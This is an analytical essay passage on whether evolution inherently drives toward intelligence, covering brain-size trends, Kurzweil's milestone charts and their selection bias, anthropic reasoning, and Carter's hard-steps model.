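The evidence for sustained growth is much better in hominins, meaning humans and our extinct relatives since the split with chimpanzees. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed the volumes of 285 fossil braincases. Many of these fossils have uncertain dates, body masses or species labels, so the researchers checked whether their results held up across 1,000 versions of the data with different plausible values, paired with 1,000 possible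 family trees.

An analysis of hominin brain size separated growth within each species from differences between species. Within species, later individuals tended to have larger brains than earlier ones. After adjusting for body mass and this growth, the analysis found no additional tendency for later species to have larger brains than earlier species. New species kept the gains their ancestors had made, and their brains then continued to grow. This contradicts the view that hominin brains grew in short bursts when new species appeared and otherwise stayed the same size.

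Brain size also increased faster in later species. The increase was slow in the early hominin *Australopithecus africanus* and much faster in *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues say this is consistent with feedback between brain size and culture, technology, language or social life. The acceleration fits Wright's account of human evolution well. But they measured only the acceleration, so we can't tell from their study which feedback caused it, if any did.

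Differences between species are also evidence against a single constant pressure toward larger brains. *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago, had a brain less than half the size of ours when other hominins had much larger ones. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* reports that its frontal lobes had nevertheless evolved a newer shape, which suggests that brain structure and brain size can change separately.

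### All life, mammals and primates

The abundance of bacteria and plants shows that the minimum across all life has not risen. The overall trend is therefore passive, although it may include driven trends in particular groups.

Large changes have been rare even among animals with well-developed brains. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* examined how the number of neurons relates to brain mass in reptiles, birds and mammals. It found only a few major shifts toward more neurons in more than 300 million years: at the origins of birds and mammals, and later in a large group of land birds and in monkeys and apes. It infers that strong constraints have kept the relationship stable elsewhere. Its method looks for abrupt shifts in this relationship, though, so it could miss gradual growth of the whole brain.

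Mammals are a harder case because their average did rise. According to Bertrand and colleagues, the earliest fossils of today's placental orders had smaller brains than their living relatives, and relative brain size generally increased over the past 66 million years. Venditti and colleagues' results suggest that a few orders account for most of the trend, although comparing only early and late averages would suggest a drive across all mammals. The mammal trend is therefore passive by McShea's definition, because the same forces don't act on most of the lineages. If the rodent trend is as solid as Venditti and colleagues' statistics imply, "mixed" would be a better description.

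More fossils would help, because the mammal study estimated ancestral brain sizes from an evolutionary tree. Jerison, Early and colleagues (2025) released digital models of 172 brains and brain cavities from living and extinct animals, covering 60 million years, in *Digitized endocasts and brains*. Researchers can use these models to compare early and late members of a group directly.

In primates the trend is driven, has lasted more than 55 million years, and can't be explained by shrinking bodies. Venditti and colleagues don't know what started it. Their candidates include social life, diet, mothers' greater investment in their young, and the use of vision to guide grasping hands. These are all features of how primates live, so a defender of the inherent-drive argument would have to show that the real cause is more general, explain why it didn't have the same effect in bats or hoofed mammals,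 and give a reason to expect it in machines.

### Why a driven trend can stop

McShea was right that a driven trend gives some reason to expect further increases, but the cause may weaken or meet an obstacle. One sign of an obstacle in mammals is that brain mass rises less steeply with body mass in the largest species, where the slope is about 44 percent lower than in the smallest. If a small mammal's descendants became ten times heavier and their expected brain mass grew fivefold, the same tenfold increase in the descendants of a very large mammal would multiply their expected brain mass by only about 2.5.

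For example, the straight line that Baker and colleagues fitted to all their species predicts a sperm whale brain of about 12 kilograms. Their curve predicts about 7 kilograms, much closer to the actual 7.8.

In the University of Reading press release, Baker calls this a "curious ceiling" and says that something prevents the largest animals' brains from getting too big. "Ceiling" is a little misleading, because the expected brain size on the curve still increases with body size, and a species can be far above the curve, as humans are. The flattening shows that growing a bigger body becomes a less effective way to get a bigger brain. It doesn't set a maximum brain size, and we can infer even less from it about intelligence, which also depends on how a brain is organised.

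Nobody yet knows what causes the curve. One possible explanation is that very large brains need too much energy. Venditti and colleagues tested this by adding the resting energy use of 572 species to their model. Energy use helped predict brain size, but the curve remained. They also tested whether brain wiring could explain the curve, using 104 species, and found no sign that it does. Baker and colleagues later traced the curve to variation within species. Among 376 vertebrates, brain size usually rose less steeply with body size in larger species than in smaller ones. It is still unclear why larger species differ in this way.

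Energy could still stop a trend in a particular lineage. If a human brain were twice as large and the rest of the body stayed the same, it would need a third of the body's resting energy instead of a fifth. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, argues that primate brains could grow substantially only when a species began to eat more fruit. He compared just 31 pairs of species and used straight lines, so the result needs checking against the curve. If he is right, a primate lineage that couldn't find enough rich food would have stopped well short of human brain size.

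The human trend toward larger brains may already have reversed. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* cites evidence that our brains were largest late in the last ice age and have shrunk within the past 10,000 years. Its mathematical model of brain growth also produces a decline of about 20 grams, but that decline begins roughly 180,000 years ago, so the model doesn't explain the timing of the recent decrease. The cause of that decrease is still unclear.

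## Whether the accelerating milestones were chosen in hindsight

Kurzweil also claims that evolution as a whole speeds up, which brain measurements can't test. His main evidence is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. He uses "Singularity" to mean a future period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. The points on the chart form a fairly straight line, but picking events more densely from recent times will produce such a line from almost any history.

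### What the chart plots

The horizontal axis shows how many years ago an event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. In the chapter on The Kurzweil Library, Kurzweil puts two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells, but only fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The gaps shrink steadily toward the present, and he takes this as a sign of continual acceleration, first in biology and then in technology.

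Kurzweil chose the events on this chart himself, but he says the line "does not depend on my particular selection of events". To support this, he made a second chart from fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. A third chart shows 28 "canonical milestones", which the physicist Theodore Modis produced by grouping similar events from different lists.

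### How selection alone produces the line

If a list-maker picks events from 1 billion, 100 million, 10 million and 1 million years ago, each gap between consecutive events is 90 percent of the time between the earlier event and the present, so the points fall on a straight line. The table shows how many notable events the list-maker could have chosen from in two invented histories. In one, notable events happen at a constant rate of one every 100,000 years. In the other, they become ten times as frequent in each successive period.

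| Listed event | Years to next listed event | Notable events in the gap, constant rate | Notable events in the gap, rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years ago | 900 million | 9,000 | 90 |
| 100 million years ago | 90 million | 900 | 90 |
| 10 million years ago | 9 million | 90 | 90 |

The line on the chart reflects the spacing the list-maker chose between milestones, so we can't tell from it whether events really became more frequent.

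A blog post from January 2006, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, made this argument about Kurzweil's data. A timeline that covers billions of years and also includes recent events needs to zoom in toward the present. Scientists often use a logarithmic scale for this, and spreading events evenly along it automatically produces Kurzweil's pattern.

The spacing doesn't even have to be very regular for the points to fall close to a line. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) lists the dates of 28 milestones in years before 2000. The gaps between them range from 35 to 90 percent of the time remaining until 2000 and average about 53 percent. This variation is large, but on a chart covering ten powers of ten, it moves a point up or down by less than half of one power. Points also can't lie far above the line, because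 an event from 1,000 years ago can't be followed by a gap of more than 1,000 years.

### Why recent events look more important

People rarely set out to make the milestones accelerate. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* suggests that someone in 1600 would have listed as many world-changing events for the previous century as we would for the twentieth. Someone today might list only "the Reformation" for that earlier century, but count radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons and the Internet as separate events.

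In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggests that this may be a general feature of memory. He suggests that people and history books give about the same amount of space to exponentially longer intervals further in the past. The period from four to eight lifetimes ago, for example, gets about as much space as the period from two to four. Only a few events from the distant past are remembered or recorded, so history always seems to speed up toward the present.

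A historian in 1525 could have found the same pattern. Schmidhuber dates Western printing to about 1444, the European rediscovery of America to 48 years later and the Reformation to 24 years after that. If the gaps keep halving, the next are 12, 6 and 3 years, and the milestones converge around 1540.

Schmidhuber found a similar pattern in his own list of turning points, which runs from the spread of modern humans out of Africa to the personal computer. The turning points converge around 2040, with the time remaining halving at each step. He warns readers to be sceptical of the pattern, because he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see the convergence.

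Some of the acceleration in human history is probably real. The 2006 post also considers population growth as an explanation. If each billion people produce breakthroughs at a constant rate, a growing population will produce them increasingly often. The post's author suspects that, for the past two thousand years, population growth matters more than the choice of milestones in hindsight. This explanation doesn't require any drive within evolution, but it can't explain the pattern over the billions of years before there were people.

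### Modis's criticism

Modis is an important critic because he supplied the data. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a review of Kurzweil's book, he says that all the data behind the milestone charts came from two of his own articles. He had collected fourteen sets of milestones and tried to make them independent, but only partly succeeded. One set consisted of his own guesses. Another, from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, came without dates, so Modis added them. The other twelve sets heavily influenced both. One of the weaker sources was a biology professor's class assignment.

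Only Sagan's list covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the Internet and included dates. Most of the others covered the shorter periods that their authors specialised in. Kurzweil counted the average of thirteen of these lists as another list, which brought his total to fifteen.

Modis doesn't conclude that the acceleration is an illusion. He thinks it is real but about to end, because natural growth follows an S-shaped curve that looks exponential only at first. He had already argued in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) that complexity was growing at its maximum rate. To measure complexity, he assumes that all his milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added is then

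Δ*C* = *I*/Δ*T*,

where *I* is the importance and Δ*T* the time to the next milestone.

This formula makes complexity depend entirely on the spacing of the list, so if the list-maker's perspective produced the spacing, it also produced the rise in complexity. The milestone that includes nuclear energy and the transistor came 45 years before the next one, so by the formula it added about 42 million times as much complexity as the origin of life, which came 1.9 billion years before the next.

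Modis's forecasts have a similar problem. In his 2024 paper, he reports that an exponential trend would have produced five new milestones between 2009 and 2021, and says none appeared. His S-curve put the next one around 2033. But *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet, about ten years earlier than he had forecast. He now expects the next one around 2050, and in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026) he still thinks the rapid rise in complexity may soon slow. A supporter of Kurzweil could equally count the smartphone as the milestone due in 2009. Unless someone decides beforehand what counts as a milestone, neither the S-curve forecast nor the exponential one can clearly fail.

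Modis himself once wrote that the fading of past events "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". In his 2025 paper, he answers that people are unlikely to forget the greatest events, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the period since the Renaissance. This is a reasonable reply about forgetting, but people can also merge old events that they still remember. Modis did this in one version of his analysis, when he sorted 56 major events into time periods that get longer by a constant factor going back, and took one average date from each. That leaves at most one milestone for each step on a logarithmic timeline, so the method itself pushes the milestones toward even logarithmic spacing.

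### Kurzweil's defence

In a talk published in a journal, Kurzweil (2006) answered the charge that he picked only events that fit. He said he had used fourteen lists by people who were not trying to prove or disprove his point, and that most of them didn't discuss acceleration at all. This is a good answer to that charge, but it doesn't address the possibility that all the lists give more detail to recent times, which their compilers could easily do without having any theory of acceleration.

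Kurzweil makes a better argument in a later talk. He points out that nobody thinks the Internet took a million years to evolve or that the Cambrian explosion happened in ten years. This compares how long each change took, which depends much less on which other events are on the list. It is convincing evidence that technology changes faster than animal bodies do. But a single jump in speed, when culture began to change faster than genes, would explain that contrast. The inherent-drive argument depends on acceleration within biological evolution as well.

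### Korotayev's hyperbola

The most detailed defence of the pattern comes from Andrey Korotayev, a researcher in Moscow who at first had serious doubts about such lists. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, re-analysed 27 of Modis's milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet. He replaced the time between milestones with its inverse, the number of milestones per year, and found that this closely follows

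*y* = 2.054/(2029 − *t*),

where *y* is the rate and *t* is the year. In 1829, 200 years before the end date, the formula gives about one milestone per century. Around 2,000 years before the end date, it gives about one per thousand years. In 2029 it divides by zero, so the rate becomes infinite.

Korotayev points out that this curve is a hyperbola, not an exponential as Kurzweil called it. Unlike an exponential, which grows ever faster but always stays finite, a hyperbola becomes infinite at a particular date. This curve accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation in the data (*R*² = 0.999).

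However, milestones spaced evenly on a logarithmic time scale produce the same type of curve. If each gap is a constant fraction *f* of the time remaining, the rate is 1/*f* divided by the time remaining, so Korotayev's 2.054 corresponds to gaps of about 49 percent of the time remaining. The close fit is also to be expected, because the gaps range from decades to billions of years. Even if each gap were a random share of the time remaining, anywhere from a third to nine tenths, *R*² on logarithmic axes would typically still be above 0.99.

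Selection can also explain why the end date is so close to our own time. If the milestones were perfectly evenly spaced counting back from 2000, the end date would be 2000. Modis's last gap, the 45 years from 1950 to 1995, is unusually long for its position and helps push the date later.

The predicted date of the singularity is very uncertain in any case. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) fitted the same kind of curve to Modis's milestones by a different method and got 2058, give or take 18 years. For a separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, they got 2016, give or take 3 years, which had already passed. They stress that the date depends heavily on where the data end.

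### Why Korotayev expects a slowdown

Korotayev doesn't think technology will explode in 2029. In the 2025 reissue of his study, *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, he compares the milestones with world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that population had followed a hyperbola for almost two thousand years, and that the curve would become infinite on 13 November 2026. A real population can't become infinite, and growth began to fall below the curve in the early 1970s, more than fifty years before that date.

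Korotayev therefore interprets 2029 as roughly when acceleration gives way to slower change, and he thinks the slowdown has probably already begun. He may be right, but the curve gives little support for this. Bellina and colleagues argue that treating the two hyperbolas as the same process is a mistake, because one describes population size and the other the rate of new milestones. Their equations also leave out limits such as scarce resources, so they can't be used to predict when a slowdown will happen.

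Bellina and colleagues offer a mechanism that could produce real acceleration. If new things come from combining old ones, the number of possible combinations grows extremely fast, and the rate of innovation can follow a hyperbola. The rate becomes infinite only when they treat innovation as continuous. When milestones come one at a time, their model predicts the next two around 2045 and 2065, and the rate passes the supposed singularity without becoming infinite.

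### Whether agreement between lists removes the bias

Korotayev's best evidence is that Modis and Panov worked independently and used completely different sources, yet their lists produce almost the same curve. The equation for Panov's list has 1.886 where the equation for Modis's has 2.054, and its end date is 2027. The two men chose very different events, and only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date on both lists.

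This makes copying unlikely, but both men could still share a bias. Suppose people in one town each list twenty landmarks between their front door and the far side of the world. Most lists will get sparser with distance, even if no two contain the same landmarks. Their agreement isn't evidence that landmarks are concentrated around that town.

Combining more lists doesn't remove a bias they all share. If each list has an independent random error of typical size *σ* and all share a bias *b*, the average of *n* lists has a random error of about *σ*/√*n* but still has the whole bias *b*. Averaging fifteen such lists would cut the random error by almost three quarters.

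Schmidhuber notes that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporary, so lists from different centuries would be a better test. If history is accelerating toward a date in this century, lists written in 1500 and 1800 should point to roughly that date, whereas if the pattern comes from perspective, each list should converge near the time it was written.

Like AI benchmark scores, records kept as events happen avoid much of the problem. Bellina and colleagues examined US patents from 1800 to 2020 and found that the number of patents has grown exponentially since about 1860, with no date at which it becomes infinite. Patents vary greatly in importance, but nobody chose them in hindsight to represent the history of the world.

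The biological milestones also have the bias that Gould and Lineweaver criticised, because they follow the lineage that led to humans. On Modis's list, all eight milestones between the extinction of the dinosaurs and the first rock art concern apes or humans. Modis accepts this, writing that "the human point of view is all that counts", but a list that ended with tool-making crows could have the same shrinking gaps.

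## What our own existence reveals about how easily intelligence evolves

Lists of milestones that lead to humans are biased because humans write them. A similar bias affects a simpler piece of evidence, that evolution produced human-level intelligence on Earth. If it hadn't, nobody would be here to notice. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some situations contain observers.

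*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) illustrates the problem with two scenarios. In the easy scenario, brains can improve in small steps from the simplest nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life produce it. In the hard scenario, evolution needs extraordinary luck, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it. The observable universe has only about 10²⁴ stars, so the whole universe would have to be vastly larger to produce even one civilisation in the hard scenario. But if it is large enough, a civilisation will appear somewhere, and its members will find that evolution produced them, just as they would in the easy scenario.

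Most other traits don't have this problem. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find prey. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably live on a planet without it, so its existence on Earth is evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve. The existence of intelligence on Earth doesn't give us the same evidence, because any planet we lived on would have it.

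### Two rules for reasoning about one's existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading approaches with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10; if tails, 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people, you know the rules, and your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

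The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if drawn at random from all observers in your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among. Here that is everyone God creates. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. After tails, only 10 people in 1,000 are, or 1 percent. The probability of heads is therefore

(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 100/101,

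or about 99 percent.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the rule that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so under SIA you should think tails is 100 times as likely before you learn your room number. Learning that the number is 10 or lower favours heads by the same factor, so the odds are even again.

| Rule | Chance of heads before you see the room number | Chance of heads afterwards |
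|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA and SIA together | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Shulman makes SIA more intuitive with the example of a radio show that flips a coin, then phones one random number from the directory on heads or 100 on tails. If your phone rings, you should strongly suspect tails. SIA treats existing as similar to getting that call. An opponent can reply that people the show doesn't phone can notice the silence, whereas people who are never created can't notice anything.

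SSA has its own difficulty, because its answer can depend on the choice of reference class. If the class in the coin example includes only people who have learned they are in the first ten rooms, learning this no longer changes the odds.

### Why SIA favours easy evolution

Suppose the easy and hard scenarios start out equally likely. Under SSA with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, our existence leaves the odds unchanged, because everyone in that class has evolved in either scenario. The easy scenario produces about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many civilisations like ours, so SIA makes it about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one.

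Ordinary evidence can hardly outweigh this. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that all the other evidence makes the hard scenario a trillion trillion (10²⁴) times as likely as the easy one. Even then, the odds would favour easy evolution by about 10⁹⁷⁶ to 1.

However, SIA counts only observers whose situation looks like ours, so it doesn't favour the fastest possible evolution. We appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and we see no sign of aliens. If intelligence usually evolved within a few million years, few civilisations would emerge on a planet as old as Earth. SIA therefore favours theories in which intelligence evolves fairly reliably but slowly, and in which something later stops civilisations from spreading across the galaxy.

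Some philosophers object to drawing such strong conclusions about biology without studying any. More strangely, SIA implies that anyone who gives even a small probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it exists. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, point out that SIA would also support a bizarre theory on which every planet has an enormous number of copies on "other planes", just because the theory contains so many observers.

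The dispute remains unresolved, and someone who accepts SIA has a strong reason to think that intelligence evolves readily. But that would do little to support the inherent-drive argument, because SIA favours theories with many observers whether evolution produces them through a drive or through passive spread on many planets. Anyone who rejects SIA has to look in the details of Earth's history for evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort.

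### Evidence from other intelligent animals

Convergent evolution provides some evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Observers must find that every change needed to produce them happened at least once, among their ancestors or in their ancestors' environment, but none of these changes had to happen again in a lineage that didn't lead to them.

Octopuses are the best example because their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that such animals give rise to a second lineage with complex learning on 1 percent or on 90 percent of planets with civilisations. Finding octopuses on Earth then makes the 90 percent figure 90 times as likely as the 1 percent figure. Crows and elephants add to the evidence, though they share more of our evolutionary history. Shulman and Bostrom conclude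 that evolving fairly complex brains from primitive nervous systems was probably not extremely difficult.

Lineweaver's objection about shared ancestry still applies, because the common ancestor of octopuses and humans may already have been very lucky. Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems appear to have evolved only once, and that the ancestor may have had other, less visible advantages. For example, separately evolved eyes all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which came from a common ancestor. Some similarly obscure feature of early neurons may have made large brains possible in both octopuses and humans.

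Animal brains may also work in ways that don't extend to human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat every human at chess but can't easily learn other tasks. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because an octopus's abilities look much more general than a chess program's, but nobody has seen an octopus lineage progress to human-level intelligence.

The absence of a second technological species is hard to interpret, because the first one may prevent others from evolving. Humans have wiped out many large animals and occupy the niche that another toolmaking species would need. Even without this interference, the first species to develop technology would probably find itself alone. Suppose six lineages would each take 60 million years on average to develop advanced technology, with a constant chance of success at any time. The first will succeed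 after about 10 million years on average, and its scientists will almost certainly count five failures, even though technology was nearly bound to evolve. The failures of octopuses, crows, parrots, dolphins and elephants are therefore weaker evidence that technology is hard to evolve than a simple count suggests.

### Carter's argument from timing

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that humans' late arrival on Earth shows that intelligence is rare. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. In roughly another billion years, the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable for complex life, so humans appeared about 80 percent of the way through the habitable period.

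Carter compared how long a planet stays habitable with how long intelligence would take to evolve on average if the planet stayed habitable forever. If the average were much shorter than the habitable period, intelligence should have appeared when Earth was young. It would be a surprising coincidence if the two were about equal, since one depends on biology and the other on the physics of stars. Carter therefore thought the average was probably much longer. Most planets would then become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved, and on the few where it did evolve, it would often appear late, as it did on Earth.

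The argument assumes that we start with almost no idea how long intelligence takes to evolve. It also assumes that nothing else delayed our arrival.

### Why very different steps take the same time

Carter proposed that intelligence requires a few hard steps, evolutionary changes that take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) illustrates a surprising consequence of this by imagining someone who has one hour to open five locks in a row by trial and error. The first lock has one dial with ten numbers, and each later lock has one more dial, so each takes ten times as long on average as the one before. The last column of the table includes only the rare attempts in which all five locks open within the hour.

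| Lock | Average time without a limit (hours) | Average time in successful attempts (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left at the end | – | 0.24 |

In successful attempts, the two easy locks take about as long as usual. The two hardest take the same time, although one is ten times as difficult, because attempts in which either takes much longer fail. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock that takes a million years on average would take only about a quarter of an hour in successful attempts. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how difficult a hard step was from the time it took on Earth.

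The time left at the end reveals more, because it depends on the number of hard steps. If a step takes *a* years on average, and *a* is much longer than *t*, the chance that it happens within *t* years is about *t*/*a*. With *n* steps, we multiply these chances together and divide by *n*!, the number of possible orders, because the steps have to happen in one particular order. The chance of finishing all of them by time *t* is then about

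*t*ⁿ / (*n*! *a*₁*a*₂…*a*ₙ).

Among the planets that finish within the habitable period *T*, the share that finish by an earlier time *t* is the expression for *t* divided by the same expression for *T*. The terms for the difficulty of the steps cancel, leaving (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. With 80 percent of the period gone and seven hard steps, this is 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent.

| Number of hard steps | Average share of the habitable period left | Chance of finishing with at least 20 percent left |
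|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 80 percent |
| 4 | 20 percent | 41 percent |
| 7 | 12.5 percent | 21 percent |
| 14 | 7 percent | 4 percent |
| 100 | 1 percent | 2 in 10 billion |

Carter at first estimated one or two hard steps, because he assumed that Earth would be habitable for 10 billion years in total. Later climate models gave a shorter period, and he raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). In a letter to *Inference*, Hanson says that roughly two to ten steps fit Earth's history.

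According to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), researchers have also used the same mathematical model since 1953 to describe how cancer develops through several rare mutations, and have confirmed that the timing of cancer follows a power law.

### What the timing can rule out

The result counts against one version of the hard scenario, in which human intelligence needed hundreds of separate, improbable steps. With that many, we would almost certainly be living much closer to the end of Earth's habitable period. The result also limits how many of these steps could have happened recently. If there were seven and the last one produced humans, the other six would be spread at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them fell within the 6 million years since our split from chimpanzees is less than 1 percent.

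However, the model limits only the number of improbable steps our ancestors needed, not how improbable each step was. A single step with a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would produce the same timing as a single step with a chance of one in ten.

It also can't detect what *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* calls a "try-once" step, which either succeeds or fails for good. Shulman and Bostrom give an example involving intelligence. Perhaps nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design to appear takes over every available niche. If few designs can grow into human-level brains, most planets will be stuck with one that can't. The planets that get a suitable design will show no unusual delay.

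Another weakness is that the model treats each step as permanent, although an asteroid could wipe out all the organisms that have taken it. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extend the model to include catastrophes that undo earlier steps. Success is then more likely when the next step follows quickly, before a catastrophe strikes. Shulman and Bostrom accept that the basic model would then underestimate the number of hard steps. They expect the effect to be fairly small at plausible rates of catastrophe, because a longer wait also gives the remaining steps more time to happen.

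### How rare intelligence might be

Carter's model assumes that the steps are hard. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate how hard they are from the dates of four changes: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. For the expected waiting time of each change, they began by giving equal probability to every power of ten between the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10¹⁹ years. They then used the dates to update these probabilities, correcting for the fact that we could observe only a history in which every change happened in time.

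The table shows the probability they gave to the hypothesis that a planet like Earth has more than a 1 percent chance of completing all the changes.

| Changes included | Before using the dates | After using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42 percent | 2.6 percent |
| Life, complex cells and intelligence | 27 percent | 0.2 percent |
| All four | 18 percent | 0.03 percent |

These numbers depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The dates do rule out very short expected waits. If complex cells took about two billion years to appear after life began, their expected wait was almost certainly not a million years. But the dates fit an expected wait of 100 billion years about as well as one of 10¹⁹ years, so the probability of extreme rarity depends mostly on how much probability Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assigned to very long waits at the start.

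They tested this by lowering the upper bound. In the model with three changes, the hypothesis that planets like Earth succeed more than a tenth of the time reaches even a 10 percent probability only if each expected wait is capped at about 40 billion years, which they consider unrealistically low. If a change needs one particular combination of *N* two-state elements, the expected wait grows in proportion to 2ᴺ, which for 100 elements is about 10³⁰. This is a good reason to take very long waits seriously, but it doesn't show that any of the four changes needed such a combination, and natural selection often avoids the need by preserving each improvement.

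New evidence could change the result. For example, a second, unrelated origin of life on Earth would show that life isn't astronomically unlikely to begin. Biologists already have similar evidence for multicellular life, which evolved more than 40 times.

Red dwarf stars provide another test. They can last about a trillion years, roughly 200 times as long as Earth's habitable period. If their planets are as suitable for life as Earth, the chance of completing *n* hard steps on one of them is about 200ⁿ times as high, which is 40,000 times for two steps and 1.6 billion times for four. Red dwarfs are also far more common than stars like the Sun, so in that case it would be very strange to find ourselves orbiting the Sun. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that planets around red dwarfs are much less habitable than Earth. Astronomers don't yet know whether this is true.

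### Whether Earth was ready earlier

In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) challenge Carter's assumption that nothing delayed our arrival. They propose that there may have been no hard steps. In their alternative, each major change happened fairly soon after Earth's environment allowed it, but the environment took billions of years to become suitable for humans.

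Their main example is oxygen. People can't live permanently where the air has less than about 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so humans could not have lived on Earth for the first 91 percent of its history. Complex cells and animals need much less oxygen, but even they probably could not have evolved until it began to build up in the air more than two billion years ago. If the slow rise of oxygen determined when humans could evolve, our late arrival is not evidence that intelligence is unlikely.

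Mills and colleagues also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. Small groups of species can disappear without leaving recognisable fossils. Biologists long believed that complex cells had acquired the ability to photosynthesise directly from bacteria only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done so separately about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known today. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know they had existed.

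A change may also happen only once because its first success prevents a second. The first microbes to produce oxygen by photosynthesis may have outcompeted potential rivals before they could evolve the same ability. A change can also destroy the conditions that made it possible. For example, life probably began in air without oxygen, and living things later added oxygen to it.

These are good reasons not to treat every unique event as improbable. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't disproved hard steps, and their explanation leaves room for at least one. Humans appeared about 400 million years after the air became suitable, and it may stay suitable for roughly another billion. If human intelligence was a single hard step within that period, it would come this early about 29 percent of the time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also tried a version of their model in which oxygen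 delayed the last two steps. That version made faster evolution more plausible, but still gave a probability of over 60 percent that the chance of success was below one in a trillion.

The rise of oxygen may have depended on luck, since the kind of photosynthesis that produces it seems to have evolved only once. Mills and colleagues accept that if this rise was unlikely, a geological version of the hard-steps model would remain viable.

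### Replies to the environmental explanation

Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, grants that each change might have waited for the right environment, but objects that this leaves the overall pattern unexplained. The major changes are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, and the gaps between them are similar to the time Earth has left. Hard steps would produce both features on average, and he thinks the match would be a remarkable coincidence without them.

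The even spacing is weaker support than it seems. Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. The longest of the four gaps between them is only two or three times the shortest. Hard steps happen at random times, so the gaps are equal on average but should usually vary much more than this on any one planet. Four random gaps would all be within a factor of three of each other only about 10 percent of the time. Some scientists also treat even spacing as a requirement for a hard step, which may have influenced the choice of candidates, just as perspective influences lists of milestones.

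Hanson also objects that the universe appears empty. He estimates that civilisations which spread visibly through space appear only about once in a million galaxies. If planets like Earth regularly produce technological species, something must stop nearly all of them from spreading. Mills and colleagues address the related puzzle of why we haven't detected alien signals, noting that astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the sky and of the possible frequencies. That is a reasonable explanation for the lack of signals, but a less convincing one for the absence of civilisations that would visibly transform whole galaxies. Still, we don't know that such expansion is possible or that many civilisations would want it, so an empty sky is uncertain evidence about how often intelligence evolves.

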